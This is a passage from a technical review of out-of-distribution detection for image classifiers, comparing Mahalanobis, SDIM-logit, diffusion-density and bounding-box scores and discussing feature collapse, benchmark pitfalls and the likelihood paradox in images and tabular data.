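| With altered images | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| With several depths | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| With both | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The add-ons need tuning, and Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 images from each dataset of the pair, including SVHN. They also tried tuning without OOD data, using adversarial examples (familiar images with small changes designed to fool the classifier) as stand-ins. This lowered the AUROC from 0.991 to 0.955 and the share of SVHN images rejected from 96.4% to 75.8%. On CIFAR-100–SVHN, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.844.

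The best figure for the class-conditional density alone is therefore 0.939, a modest gain over the softmax. Once a logistic regression has learned the weights from examples of SVHN, the combined score is a trained detector that takes densities as inputs, rather than a log-density itself.

### Supervised Deep InfoMax

Lee and colleagues accept whatever features the classifier has learned. Supervised Deep InfoMax (SDIM), the method behind the rejection rule of Wang and Yiu, trains an encoder so that its outputs fit one Gaussian per class. Wang later proposed SDIM-logit, which leaves an existing classifier unchanged and trains a small encoder on its logits, the raw class scores that enter the softmax. Its loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

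loss = α J_MI + β J_NLL + γ J_LM

- J_MI rewards mutual information between the encoder's input and its output, so that the output keeps information about the input. A second network estimates a lower bound on it by learning to tell matching input–output pairs from mismatched ones.
- J_NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the output under the correct class. Reducing it draws each image towards its own class's Gaussian.
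- J_LM lowers the likelihood of the output under the wrong classes, which keeps the Gaussians apart.

The third term supplies the push away from wrong classes that ordinary class-conditional training lacks.

The encoder in SDIM-logit takes little compute to train. It adds about 12,000 parameters to a classifier with 21 million, and training it for 40 epochs with ResNet-18 took about 13 minutes on one graphics card. The table gives Wang's results on CIFAR-10–SVHN, with thresholds at the 1st and 2nd percentiles of the training scores. ResNeXt-29 is a larger convolutional network.

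| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | SVHN rejected, 1st percentile | SVHN rejected, 2nd percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDIM | about 92% | 94.24% | 95.81% |
| SDIM-logit, ResNet-18 | 95.01% | 98.40% | 98.75% |
| SDIM-logit, ResNeXt-29 | 95.24% | 98.54% | 98.77% |

At the 1st percentile, the logit versions also rejected about 4% of clean CIFAR-10 test images. Wang attributes the improvement over the original SDIM to the more accurate base classifiers. That is plausible, but Wang reports false rejection rates only for the logit versions, so stricter effective thresholds could explain part of the improvement.

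Ten logits are enough because a density also uses their overall level, which cancels in the softmax. Suppose airplane photographs typically have a logit of 12 for "airplane" and 0 for every other class. An unfamiliar image with a logit of 5 for "airplane" and −7 for the others gets the same softmax probabilities, but its logits are far from the usual ones.

The SVHN results are also unusually good. The Mahalanobis score on the last features alone rejected 54.5% of SVHN images at a similar false rejection rate. Järve and colleagues found that the best of nine detectors on ResNet-18 features rejected about 81%. These experiments used different networks, and the base network can matter as much as the score, so a fair comparison would run SDIM-logit and the Mahalanobis score on the same trained classifier.

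A density fitted to features instead of pixels can still react to changes in style, and SDIM-logit also rejects many images that it would have classified correctly. Wang tested it on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. At the mildest level, the ResNeXt version rejected 29.9% of the images, although its accuracy without rejection was 87.6%. Its accuracy on the accepted images was 97.9%, so about six in ten of the rejected images would have been classified correctly.

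### Features that merge distinct inputs

A density over features can detect an unfamiliar image only if the network gives that image features unlike those of the training images. In feature collapse, the network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same point, and no density fitted afterwards can separate them.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues try to prevent this during training, then fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, as Lee and colleagues do. They score an input by the marginal density of its features, the sum of p(z|y)p(y) over the classes, and treat a low density as a sign that the input is OOD. If the density is high, the softmax probabilities show whether the input is ambiguous between classes. The method doesn't need OOD data, altered images or a combination of layers. In the 2023 version, Mukhoti and colleagues use it to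 examine whether two more complex uncertainty methods depend mainly on well-behaved features.

The remedy has two parts, residual connections and spectral normalization. A residual block adds a correction g(z) to its input z. Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and so limits how strongly g can react to a change. If g never stretches distances by more than a factor c, then for any two inputs a and b

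(1 − c) ‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖(a + g(a)) − (b + g(b))‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖a − b‖

The left-hand inequality prevents collapse, and the right-hand one stops small input changes from causing large feature changes. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) uses the same remedy with a different output layer. It also normalizes the batch normalization layers, which can stretch distances too.

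The protection is weaker than the inequality suggests. With c = 0.5, eight blocks in a row guarantee only that two inputs keep at least 1/256 of their original distance. At c = 1 the guarantee disappears, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the method as normalizing each layer to that value. A continuous network that turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features must also map some distinct inputs to the same point, so the remedy can make collapse less likely but cannot rule it out.

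Later work looks for alternatives to spectral normalization. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that spectral normalization requires residual networks and does not explicitly preserve information specific to each input. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats feature collapse as an obstacle to single-pass uncertainty estimation.

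### Diffusion densities on features

A Gaussian may be too simple for real features, so in 2025 two teams, Ding and colleagues and Järve and colleagues, replaced it with diffusion models. Both teams trained models with and without class information but reached different conclusions about its value.

Ding and colleagues used ImageNet as the training dataset and averaged their results over four OOD sets. For the class-conditional version, they took the class c that the encoder's own classifier predicted, computed log p(z|c), and rejected the image if the result was below a single threshold. The table gives AUROCs for this method and the Mahalanobis score on six encoders trained with labels. ViT, Swin and DeiT are transformers, and the other three are convolutional networks.

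| Encoder | Diffusion, no class | Diffusion, predicted class | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.9518 | 0.9635 | 0.9602 |
| Swin | 0.9158 | 0.9197 | 0.9216 |
| DeiT | 0.8293 | 0.8379 | 0.8503 |
| RepVGG | 0.8201 | 0.8335 | 0.8607 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.8322 | 0.8412 | 0.8833 |
| BiT | 0.8172 | 0.8283 | 0.8662 |

Conditioning on the class improved the AUROC for every encoder, by 0.004 to 0.013. With ViT, it reduced the share of OOD images accepted at a 5% false rejection rate from 22.8% to 17.1%. But the Mahalanobis score did better than the more flexible class-conditional diffusion model on five of the six encoders. Ding and colleagues suggest that the convolutional features may have too many dimensions for their model. These features have at least 2,048 dimensions, compared with 768 for ViT.

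Järve and colleagues used ResNet-18 classifiers trained on the in-distribution dataset. They reported results separately for near-OOD data, which resembles the training data in content and style, and far-OOD data, which clearly differs from it. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training dataset | OOD data | No class | With class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.8729 | 0.8722 |
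| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.9174 | 0.9170 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.5224 | 0.5002 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.6383 | 0.6072 |

The near-OOD results follow the same pattern as the far-OOD ones given earlier, with almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and a loss on ImageNet-200.

### Why the two results differ

The ImageNet-200 result is weak evidence against class labels, because the diffusion model already performed poorly without them. A single Gaussian that ignores classes and correlations between features reached an AUROC of 0.709 on near-OOD and 0.772 on far-OOD data, well above the diffusion model. If the diffusion model was too small for 200 classes, as Järve and colleagues suggest, learning a separate density for each class would make the task even harder.

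The diffusion model worked well on CIFAR-10, where the ln K bound predicts a negligible effect if the model's class densities and marginal density are consistent with each other. The bound rises from 2.3 nats for CIFAR-10's 10 classes to 6.9 nats for ImageNet's 1,000, so Ding and colleagues' model had more room to benefit.

The choice of class at test time may matter too. Ding and colleagues use the class predicted by the encoder's classifier, which is separate from the density model. On an unfamiliar image, the classifier may predict a class under which the density model gives the image a low likelihood, and this lowers the score. They do not test this explanation, and Järve and colleagues do not specify which class they supply.

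The encoders also differ. Ding and colleagues' supervised encoders were trained on ImageNet-21K, which has far more classes than the 1,000 in the test, so their features may capture more distinctions. Running both density models on the same features, with the same rule for choosing the class, would separate these causes.

Labels did help Järve and colleagues in another way. For each of the classifier's five most likely classes, they measured how well the diffusion model removed noise when given that class, then applied a softmax to the five results and used the largest value as the score. This raised the far-OOD AUROC from 0.638 to 0.857 on ImageNet-200 but lowered it from 0.917 to 0.904 on CIFAR-10. However, the score compares classes with one another, as a posterior probability does, rather than measuring how well an image fits its best class.

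### What a classifier's features leave out

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the whole approach is mistaken. Training rewards a classifier for learning features that separate its training classes from each other, not from everything else, so an unfamiliar image may have features just like those of a familiar class.

Their simplest example is a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they used dogs as the OOD data, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. The training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

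To test for the same problem on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier on examples of both familiar and OOD features to tell them apart. They treated this "oracle's" performance on new images as the best that any feature-based detector could achieve. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes, the oracle was far from perfect with standard networks. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels on a huge image collection, it fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC.

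Li and colleagues also found that detectors often fail to use information that the features contain. They reduced the features to between 32 and 256 principal components, the directions of greatest variation across familiar and OOD data together, and kept the number that worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 0.10 on average. But the best choice depended on the OOD data, so a designer who has only familiar data cannot know which directions to keep. With one transformer, the directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals.

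They also show that a model that fits the density worse can detect OOD inputs better. Suppose familiar inputs follow N(0, 1) and OOD inputs follow N(2, 1). Ranking by the true density gives an AUROC of 0.855, because inputs far to the left get high OOD scores even though OOD inputs are rare there. A model N(μ, 1) with μ far below zero fits the familiar data very poorly, but its OOD score increases from left to right, which gives the best possible AUROC of 0.921.

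Li and colleagues saw a similar effect with real features. They fitted the Mahalanobis model to ResNet-50 features and gradually replaced the model's covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The likelihood of familiar images fell at each step, while detection of ImageNet-OOD improved. In contrast, when Ding and colleagues varied the size and training of their diffusion model on DINOv2 features, the models with lower BPD on familiar data detected OOD images better.

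These results are compatible because Ding and colleagues compared models that differed in how well they had learned the same density, while Li and colleagues changed how much each direction counts toward the distance. A deviation of 0.5 in a direction with variance 0.01 adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, but only 0.25 under the identity matrix. If such low-variance directions carry little information about new classes, reducing their weight helps. Lee and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance outperformed Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10–TinyImageNet, so the best weighting differs between datasets.

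### How far the objection reaches

The objection is strongest for near-OOD data. House numbers differ from animals and vehicles in so many ways that features learned for ten classes are usually enough to detect them, with AUROCs above 0.9 on CIFAR-10–SVHN. Success on that pair is weak evidence that the same features would detect a new kind of animal.

The oracle is also weaker evidence than Li and colleagues claim. It is a linear classifier, so it measures only how well a flat boundary can separate the two sets of features. If OOD features surround a familiar class on all sides, a linear classifier does poorly while the distance to the class mean works well. Some of the error they call irreducible may come from the oracle's linearity. The overlap between cats and dogs is harder to dismiss, although Li and colleagues show it in only two dimensions.

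One response is to use features from encoders with broader training. Ding and colleagues tested encoders trained without labels and found that the diffusion density had an average AUROC of 0.932 with DINOv2 but only 0.638 with MAE, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of detector. They found the same in a medical test where the in-distribution images showed tissue without tumours. An encoder trained on tissue images gave an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.613 for one trained on everyday photographs. Li and colleagues also find that broad pretraining helps, but that the missing distinctions appear very slowly as models grow.

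Another approach is to add unfamiliar images to the training data. Li and colleagues tested this by training a network on keyboards, porcupines and a third class for everything else, made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the third class but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

A designer can also try to keep more information about each image, for example with spectral normalization, the mutual-information term in SDIM, or features from earlier layers, as Lee and colleagues do. In SDIM-logit, however, the mutual-information term can preserve only what the ten logits contain. The original SDIM encodes the image itself, yet it rejected fewer SVHN images than SDIM-logit. On CIFAR-10–SVHN, a more accurate classifier seems to have mattered more than preserved detail.

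Features that kept all the information in an image would bring back the difficulties of pixel space. The diffusion model DiT, for example, works on compressed images that have to keep enough detail to reconstruct the picture. Li and colleagues found that a DiT trained on ImageNet did very badly at detecting photographs of textures as out-of-distribution, because it often reconstructed them accurately without having trained on them.

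They illustrate the opposite need, to discard detail, with a dataset of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A density that records the breed would make every dog look 100 times more unusual than every cat, and this difference is useless for detecting other animals. Features that record only "dog" or "cat" avoid this problem, but they may also discard whatever distinguishes a wolf from a dog. That loss matters only if the user wants wolves rejected, which cannot be determined from the training images.

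## Judging a detector from dataset pairs

A high AUROC on CIFAR-10–SVHN shows that a detector can separate house numbers from small photographs of animals and vehicles, but not how it does so. The two datasets differ in subject, smoothness, colour and fine texture, and any of these differences may be enough to separate them. No detector can beat chance against every possible OOD distribution, so a result on one pair is evidence only about data that differs from the training set in similar ways.

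The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) calls OOD data far-OOD when its style, as well as its classes, obviously differs from the training data. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), places SVHN in the far-OOD group for CIFAR-10 because digits differ from the training photographs in both meaning and low-level statistics. FashionMNIST–MNIST is harder to label as near- or far-OOD because clothes and digits are unrelated objects, but both datasets show a single light shape on a black background. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) lists FashionMNIST as near-OOD for a model trained on MNIST.

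### How easily the pairs separate

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, measured how different the datasets in each pair are by training classifiers to tell them apart. A linear support vector machine, which looks for a flat boundary between two sets of points, separated FashionMNIST from MNIST completely but misclassified about 18% of CIFAR-10 images and 15% of SVHN images. A network with only three hidden units, given just the first 30 principal components of each image, misclassified 4.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.9% of SVHN images.

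High dimension alone does not explain the perfect separation of the first pair. A flat boundary can usually separate randomly labelled points only if there are fewer than about twice as many points as dimensions, and here there are tens of thousands of images in 784 dimensions.

Just and Ghosal conclude that the datasets do not overlap, so overlap cannot explain the likelihood paradox. Their evidence does not fully support this, especially on CIFAR-10–SVHN, where the small network still made mistakes. Their classifiers were also trained on both datasets, whereas a density model is trained on only one. Even if two datasets are separable, ranking by density may fail to separate them. In the earlier example of two Gaussians with slightly different standard deviations, someone who knew both distributions could separate them almost perfectly, yet ranking by density put them in the wrong order.

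The experiment does show that three hidden units and 30 numbers per image are nearly enough for either pair, so a detector needs no concept of a dog or a digit.

### A single Gaussian as a baseline

Just and Ghosal also fitted densities to the training dataset alone. Their simplest model was a single Gaussian over all pixel values, with a full covariance matrix to capture the correlation between every pair of values. They compared it with two flows built from fully connected networks, the masked autoregressive flow (MAF) and the block neural autoregressive flow (BNAF). They could not train BNAF on CIFAR-10 because it needed too many parameters. The table gives the AUROCs.

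| Model | FashionMNIST–MNIST | CIFAR-10–SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Full-covariance Gaussian | 0.865 | 1.0 |
| MAF, 5 flow steps | 0.918 | 1.0 |
| MAF, 10 flow steps | 0.735 | 1.0 |
| BNAF | 0.5 | – |

These values come from a logistic regression fitted to the likelihoods of both datasets. The regression learns from the OOD data whether higher or lower likelihood means familiar, so it can hide cases where the OOD data scored higher. On average, the Gaussian and both MAFs correctly gave familiar data the higher likelihood. BNAF gave digits a higher average than clothing (1,943 against 1,906), although the paper states that familiar data never scored lower.

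The Gaussian's success on CIFAR-10–SVHN is surprising, because house numbers have less pixel variance than photographs and earlier models preferred them. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ that fits the familiar data well, the gap between the average log-likelihoods of familiar and OOD data is

familiar average − OOD average ≈ ½ [Tr(Σ⁻¹S) − D]

where S is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over the OOD data. Tr(Σ⁻¹S) adds up, over the D principal directions of the familiar data, how much the OOD data varies in each direction relative to the familiar data. The reported averages are 5,060 for CIFAR-10 and −199,300 for SVHN, which implies an average ratio of about 134. House numbers must therefore vary far more than photographs in some directions where photographs hardly vary at all. These are probably patterns of fine detail, such as small differences between neighbouring pixels. The Gaussian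 has no way to represent an object, so a perfect score on this pair can come from pixel statistics alone.

Models that fit the data better did not always detect OOD images better. On FashionMNIST, the average test log-likelihood rose from 294 for the Gaussian to 613, 1,749 and 1,906 for the three flows, while the AUROC went from 0.865 to 0.918, 0.735 and 0.5. Rotating the images onto their principal axes before training raised BNAF's AUROC to 0.83. A rotation preserves volumes, so it leaves the true density of every image unchanged, and the improvement must come from what the flow learned. Keeping only the first 100 axes raised the AUROC to 0.991. For CIFAR-10, Just and Ghosal kept 2,500 of 3,072 axes. A designer would need a way to choose how many to keep without looking at OOD images.

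### Tests that a careful evaluator adds

Swapping the training and out-of-distribution datasets shows whether a detector has learned anything from its training data. A score that ignores the training data, such as file size, has an AUROC of a in one direction and 1 − a in the other, so the two values add up to 1. A perfect detector's values add up to 2. In Kim and Yoon's experiments, Glow's two AUROCs add up to 1.07 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but to 1.74 for FashionMNIST and MNIST. Glow's AUROC of 0.992 on SVHN–CIFAR-10 is therefore almost entirely due to SVHN's house numbers being simpler than CIFAR-10's photographs, rather than to training on SVHN.

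Constant images and random noise test the two extremes of complexity. Likelihood alone rejects noise but accepts constant images. Serrà and colleagues averaged noise over increasingly large blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose as they did so. An evaluator needs both extremes because a correction can fix detection on one and make it fail on the other, as subtracting the compressed size did with VAEs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds "extreme-OOD" datasets to existing benchmarks because some detectors can fail on the data that researchers assume to be easiest.

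Trivial baselines show how much of a result needs a learned density. Rejecting small files works well on CIFAR-10–SVHN, and the single Gaussian is another useful comparison. For a third, Rajasekaran and colleagues recorded only the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer of a trained ResNet-18, then measured the Mahalanobis distance of these few numbers from their training average. This score ignores where anything is in the image, yet it reached 0.997 on SVHN. It reached only 0.798 on MNIST digits, which are also far-OOD for CIFAR-10.

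Near-OOD data removes most of these shortcuts. CIFAR-100 is the usual choice for CIFAR-10 because both come from 80 Million Tiny Images and differ little in style. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that near-OOD inputs are also more common in practice than far-OOD ones. A medical system will often receive data from patients with unusual combinations of diseases, and less often from a completely broken sensor.

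An average over CIFAR-100 still mixes easy and hard cases. Using a network trained on CIFAR-10, Winkens and colleagues measured detection separately for each CIFAR-100 class and ordered the classes by similarity to the training classes. Leopards, for example, resemble CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, while oranges and oak trees have no similar class there. Detection was generally worse for the more similar classes.

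The evaluator must also check that the OOD images are in fact OOD. Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, a collection of scene photographs, because their content overlapped with CIFAR's classes and a detector would have been right to accept them.

Holding out classes from a single dataset controls style even more tightly. For instance, one can train on six CIFAR-10 classes and use the other four as OOD data, so every image comes from the same source. But this makes the task small, and the result depends on which classes are left out. Dogs are much harder to detect when the training data includes cats, so it makes sense to average over several splits.

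Training a model several times shows whether a difference between detectors is larger than chance variation. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained each CIFAR model three times. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score had a mean near-OOD AUROC of 0.842, with a standard deviation of 0.024 between runs. The standard deviation for a nearest-neighbour score was 0.002. An improvement of 0.01 over a single Mahalanobis run would therefore be weak evidence of a better detector.

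Finally, the OOD test images must not be used for tuning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 TinyImageNet images for tuning, and the TinyImageNet images come from 20 categories that do not appear in the OOD test data. Some leakage remains because other TinyImageNet images, which share the same style, serve as near-OOD test data.

Under these rules, the version of the Mahalanobis score that combines several depths averaged a far-OOD AUROC of only 0.739 on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues had reported 0.991 on CIFAR-10–SVHN after tuning on SVHN images. The networks and test sets differ, so tuning may not explain the whole drop. Such tuning persists in some newer work. Rajasekaran and colleagues chose one setting of their Mahalanobis distance after trying a wide range of values, and the comparison they show uses test data.

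### How rankings change with the OOD data

OpenOOD tests detectors on the same trained networks, which makes their scores comparable. For networks trained on either CIFAR dataset, the near-OOD group is TinyImageNet and the other CIFAR dataset, and the far-OOD group is MNIST, SVHN, Places365 and a set of textures.

The table gives average AUROCs for five scores on ResNet-18. The first four come from Zhang, Yang and colleagues. The relative Mahalanobis score compares the distance to the nearest class with the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all classes together, much as a background model corrects a pixel likelihood. The nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to the closest training features. The last score comes from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026). It divides each class's training images into clusters, records the range of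 every monitored activation within each cluster, and counts how many of a new image's activations fall outside these ranges.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.802 | 0.829 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
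| Bounding boxes | 0.907 | 0.945 | 0.775 | 0.880 |

On CIFAR-100, the bounding-box score is by far the best of the five on far-OOD data, but it does worse than the top softmax probability on near-OOD data. The plain Mahalanobis score, which ranks images exactly as a generative classifier with Gaussian features would, is below the softmax baseline in every column. Comparing it with the score from a single Gaussian fitted to all classes raises its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.587 to 0.802.

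An experiment with the bounding-box score suggests why different detectors do best on the two groups. Using only the last features of a network trained on CIFAR-100, the score had an AUROC of 0.835 on far-OOD data and 0.796 on near-OOD data. Adding activations from the last four convolutional layers raised the far-OOD AUROC to 0.899 but lowered the near-OOD AUROC to 0.762. Earlier layers respond to edges, colours and short-range textures, which distinguish house numbers from photographs but not one kind of photograph from another. A designer who tuned this detector on SVHN would therefore add layers that make it worse at detecting new kinds of object.

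The choice of class also matters when there are many similar classes. The bounding-box score normally compares an image only with its predicted class. Averaging the score over all classes, weighted by predicted probability, raised the near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.775 to 0.800 but changed it by less than 0.001 on CIFAR-10.

The combined detector of Rajasekaran and colleagues uses a similar contrast. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, their Mahalanobis score did better than nearest neighbours on SVHN (0.997 against 0.927) but worse on CIFAR-100 (0.828 against 0.897). Adding the two scores gave 0.991 on SVHN and 0.901 on CIFAR-100.

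Detectors that use large pretrained models still do better on some dataset pairs than on others. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the detector reached an AUROC of 1.000 on MNIST and 0.918 on CIFAR-100. Results also depend on the pretrained model. In one comparison in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), the same score had an FPR@95 of 32.4% on textures with CLIP and 93.7% with SigLIP2, another image–text model.

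Zhang, Yang and colleagues labeled the OOD datasets for CIFAR as near or far based on their content. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so they grouped its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Near-OOD data is therefore harder to detect on ImageNet by construction.

They also tested whether detectors wrongly reject familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, by adding corrupted and restyled ImageNet pictures to the in-distribution data. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 0.10, so style strongly affects their scores. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* also reports that different kinds of shift receive overlapping scores. For CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 0.84 against five kinds of OOD data, but a classifier given only that score identified the kind correctly about half the time.

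OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out detectors based on generative models, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues consider less competitive and unproven on data as large as ImageNet. There is therefore less near-OOD evidence on pixel likelihoods, and what there is is not encouraging. Serrà and colleagues found that subtracting the compressed size greatly improved PixelCNN++ on SVHN but lowered its AUROC on TinyImageNet from 0.642 to 0.589.

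### What a detection rate means when OOD inputs are rare

Even a detector that does well on the right kind of data can raise mostly false alarms. At its 1st-percentile threshold, SDIM-logit with ResNet-18 rejects 4.10% of CIFAR-10 test images and 98.40% of SVHN images. Suppose it processes 100,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are OOD:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 984 | 16 | 1,000 |
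| In-distribution | 4,059 | 94,941 | 99,000 |
| All inputs | 5,043 | 94,957 | 100,000 |

Only 984 of the 5,043 rejected inputs are OOD, or about one in five. In general, if π is the share of inputs that are OOD, d the share of OOD inputs that the detector rejects and f the share of familiar inputs that it rejects, then

share of rejections that are OOD = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With 1 OOD input in 1,000, the share of rejections that are correct drops to 2.3%. If half of all inputs are OOD, it rises to 96%. Calibration makes a large difference when OOD inputs are rare. If the threshold had falsely rejected only 1% of in-distribution inputs, as its percentile suggests, with the same detection rate, about half of the rejections in the table would have been correct.

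Whether one in five is acceptable depends on what happens to rejected inputs. If a person reviews them, that person checks about 5,000 inputs instead of 100,000, and the detector misses only 16 OOD cases. If the system discards them, it loses 4,059 usable inputs to stop 984 OOD ones.

AUROC does not reflect this problem because it compares one random familiar input with one random OOD input, so it doesn't depend on π. It also averages over all thresholds, including those that would reject half of the familiar data. Any concave ROC curve through this detector's operating point has an area of at least (1 + d − f)/2, or 0.97, which looks nearly perfect even though four out of five rejections are wrong.

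The precision–recall curve plots the share of rejections that are correct against the share of OOD inputs caught, so it depends on π. Published values use the benchmark's mix of familiar and OOD images, such as the 9,000 familiar images in OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 test and the 26,032 test images in SVHN. At the same threshold, 98.6% of rejections would be correct on that mix. An evaluator should recalculate this figure for the share of OOD inputs expected in use.

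### Whether the paradox extends beyond images

The likelihood paradox seems to be much rarer in tabular data than in images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested plain likelihood on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a collection of anomaly detection tasks. They trained a flow called NICE on half of the normal data and tested it on the other half together with all the anomalies. NICE's average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of 14 methods, and it fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast.

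Kim and colleagues argue that a low AUROC alone does not prove a paradox, since the task may be hard for every method. They define the paradox as a case where most of the comparison methods beat the likelihood, and all those that beat it do so by a large margin. No dataset met this definition. On yeast, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.465, but 8 of the 13 other methods also scored below 0.5.

Requiring even the smallest margin to be large is very strict, because one method that barely beats the likelihood is enough to rule out a paradox. But the conclusion does not depend on this choice, because the largest margin by which any method beat the likelihood on any of the 47 datasets was 0.166, while the gap between Glow and good detectors on CIFAR-10–SVHN exceeds 0.8. A more serious weakness is that Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on the test data, so the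 absolute figures are probably too high.

The first proposed explanation is that tabular data has fewer dimensions than images. Most ADBench datasets have under 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose each feature independently favours the OOD input by 0.1 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 1 nat. Over D features, the average advantage grows with D, but the standard deviation grows only with √D. The AUROC is then about 0.38 with 10 features, 0.16 with 100 and practically zero with 3,072.

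They tested this by reducing images to between 30 and 1,024 components and training a flow on the result:

| Dataset pair | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10–SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100–SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| SVHN–CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

With fewer components, AUROCs above and below 0.5 both move towards 0.5, as the calculation predicts. The reversal remains, however, with 30 components, and many tabular datasets have more than 30 features. Low dimension can therefore weaken a reversal, but it doesn't explain why tabular data shows almost none.

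The second explanation is that table columns are less correlated than neighbouring pixels, so a flow has fewer local patterns to exploit. Kim and colleagues measure this indirectly by dividing the estimated intrinsic dimension by the number of features. The ratio is at most 0.02 for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but between 0.39 and 0.81 for the four tabular datasets they list alongside them. They also report that the ratio was below 0.5 for 82% of the 28 datasets on which the likelihood did not rank among the top two methods, but this figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding share for the other 19.

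This may be partly because anomalies in tables are often scattered, irregular records, which should take more nats to describe than the training data. A reversal requires OOD data that takes fewer, as house numbers do compared with photographs. If so, the tabular tasks resemble the image pair SVHN–CIFAR-10, which shows no reversal either. A table with unusually regular anomalies, such as a plausible value repeated by a faulty sensor, would be a harder test.
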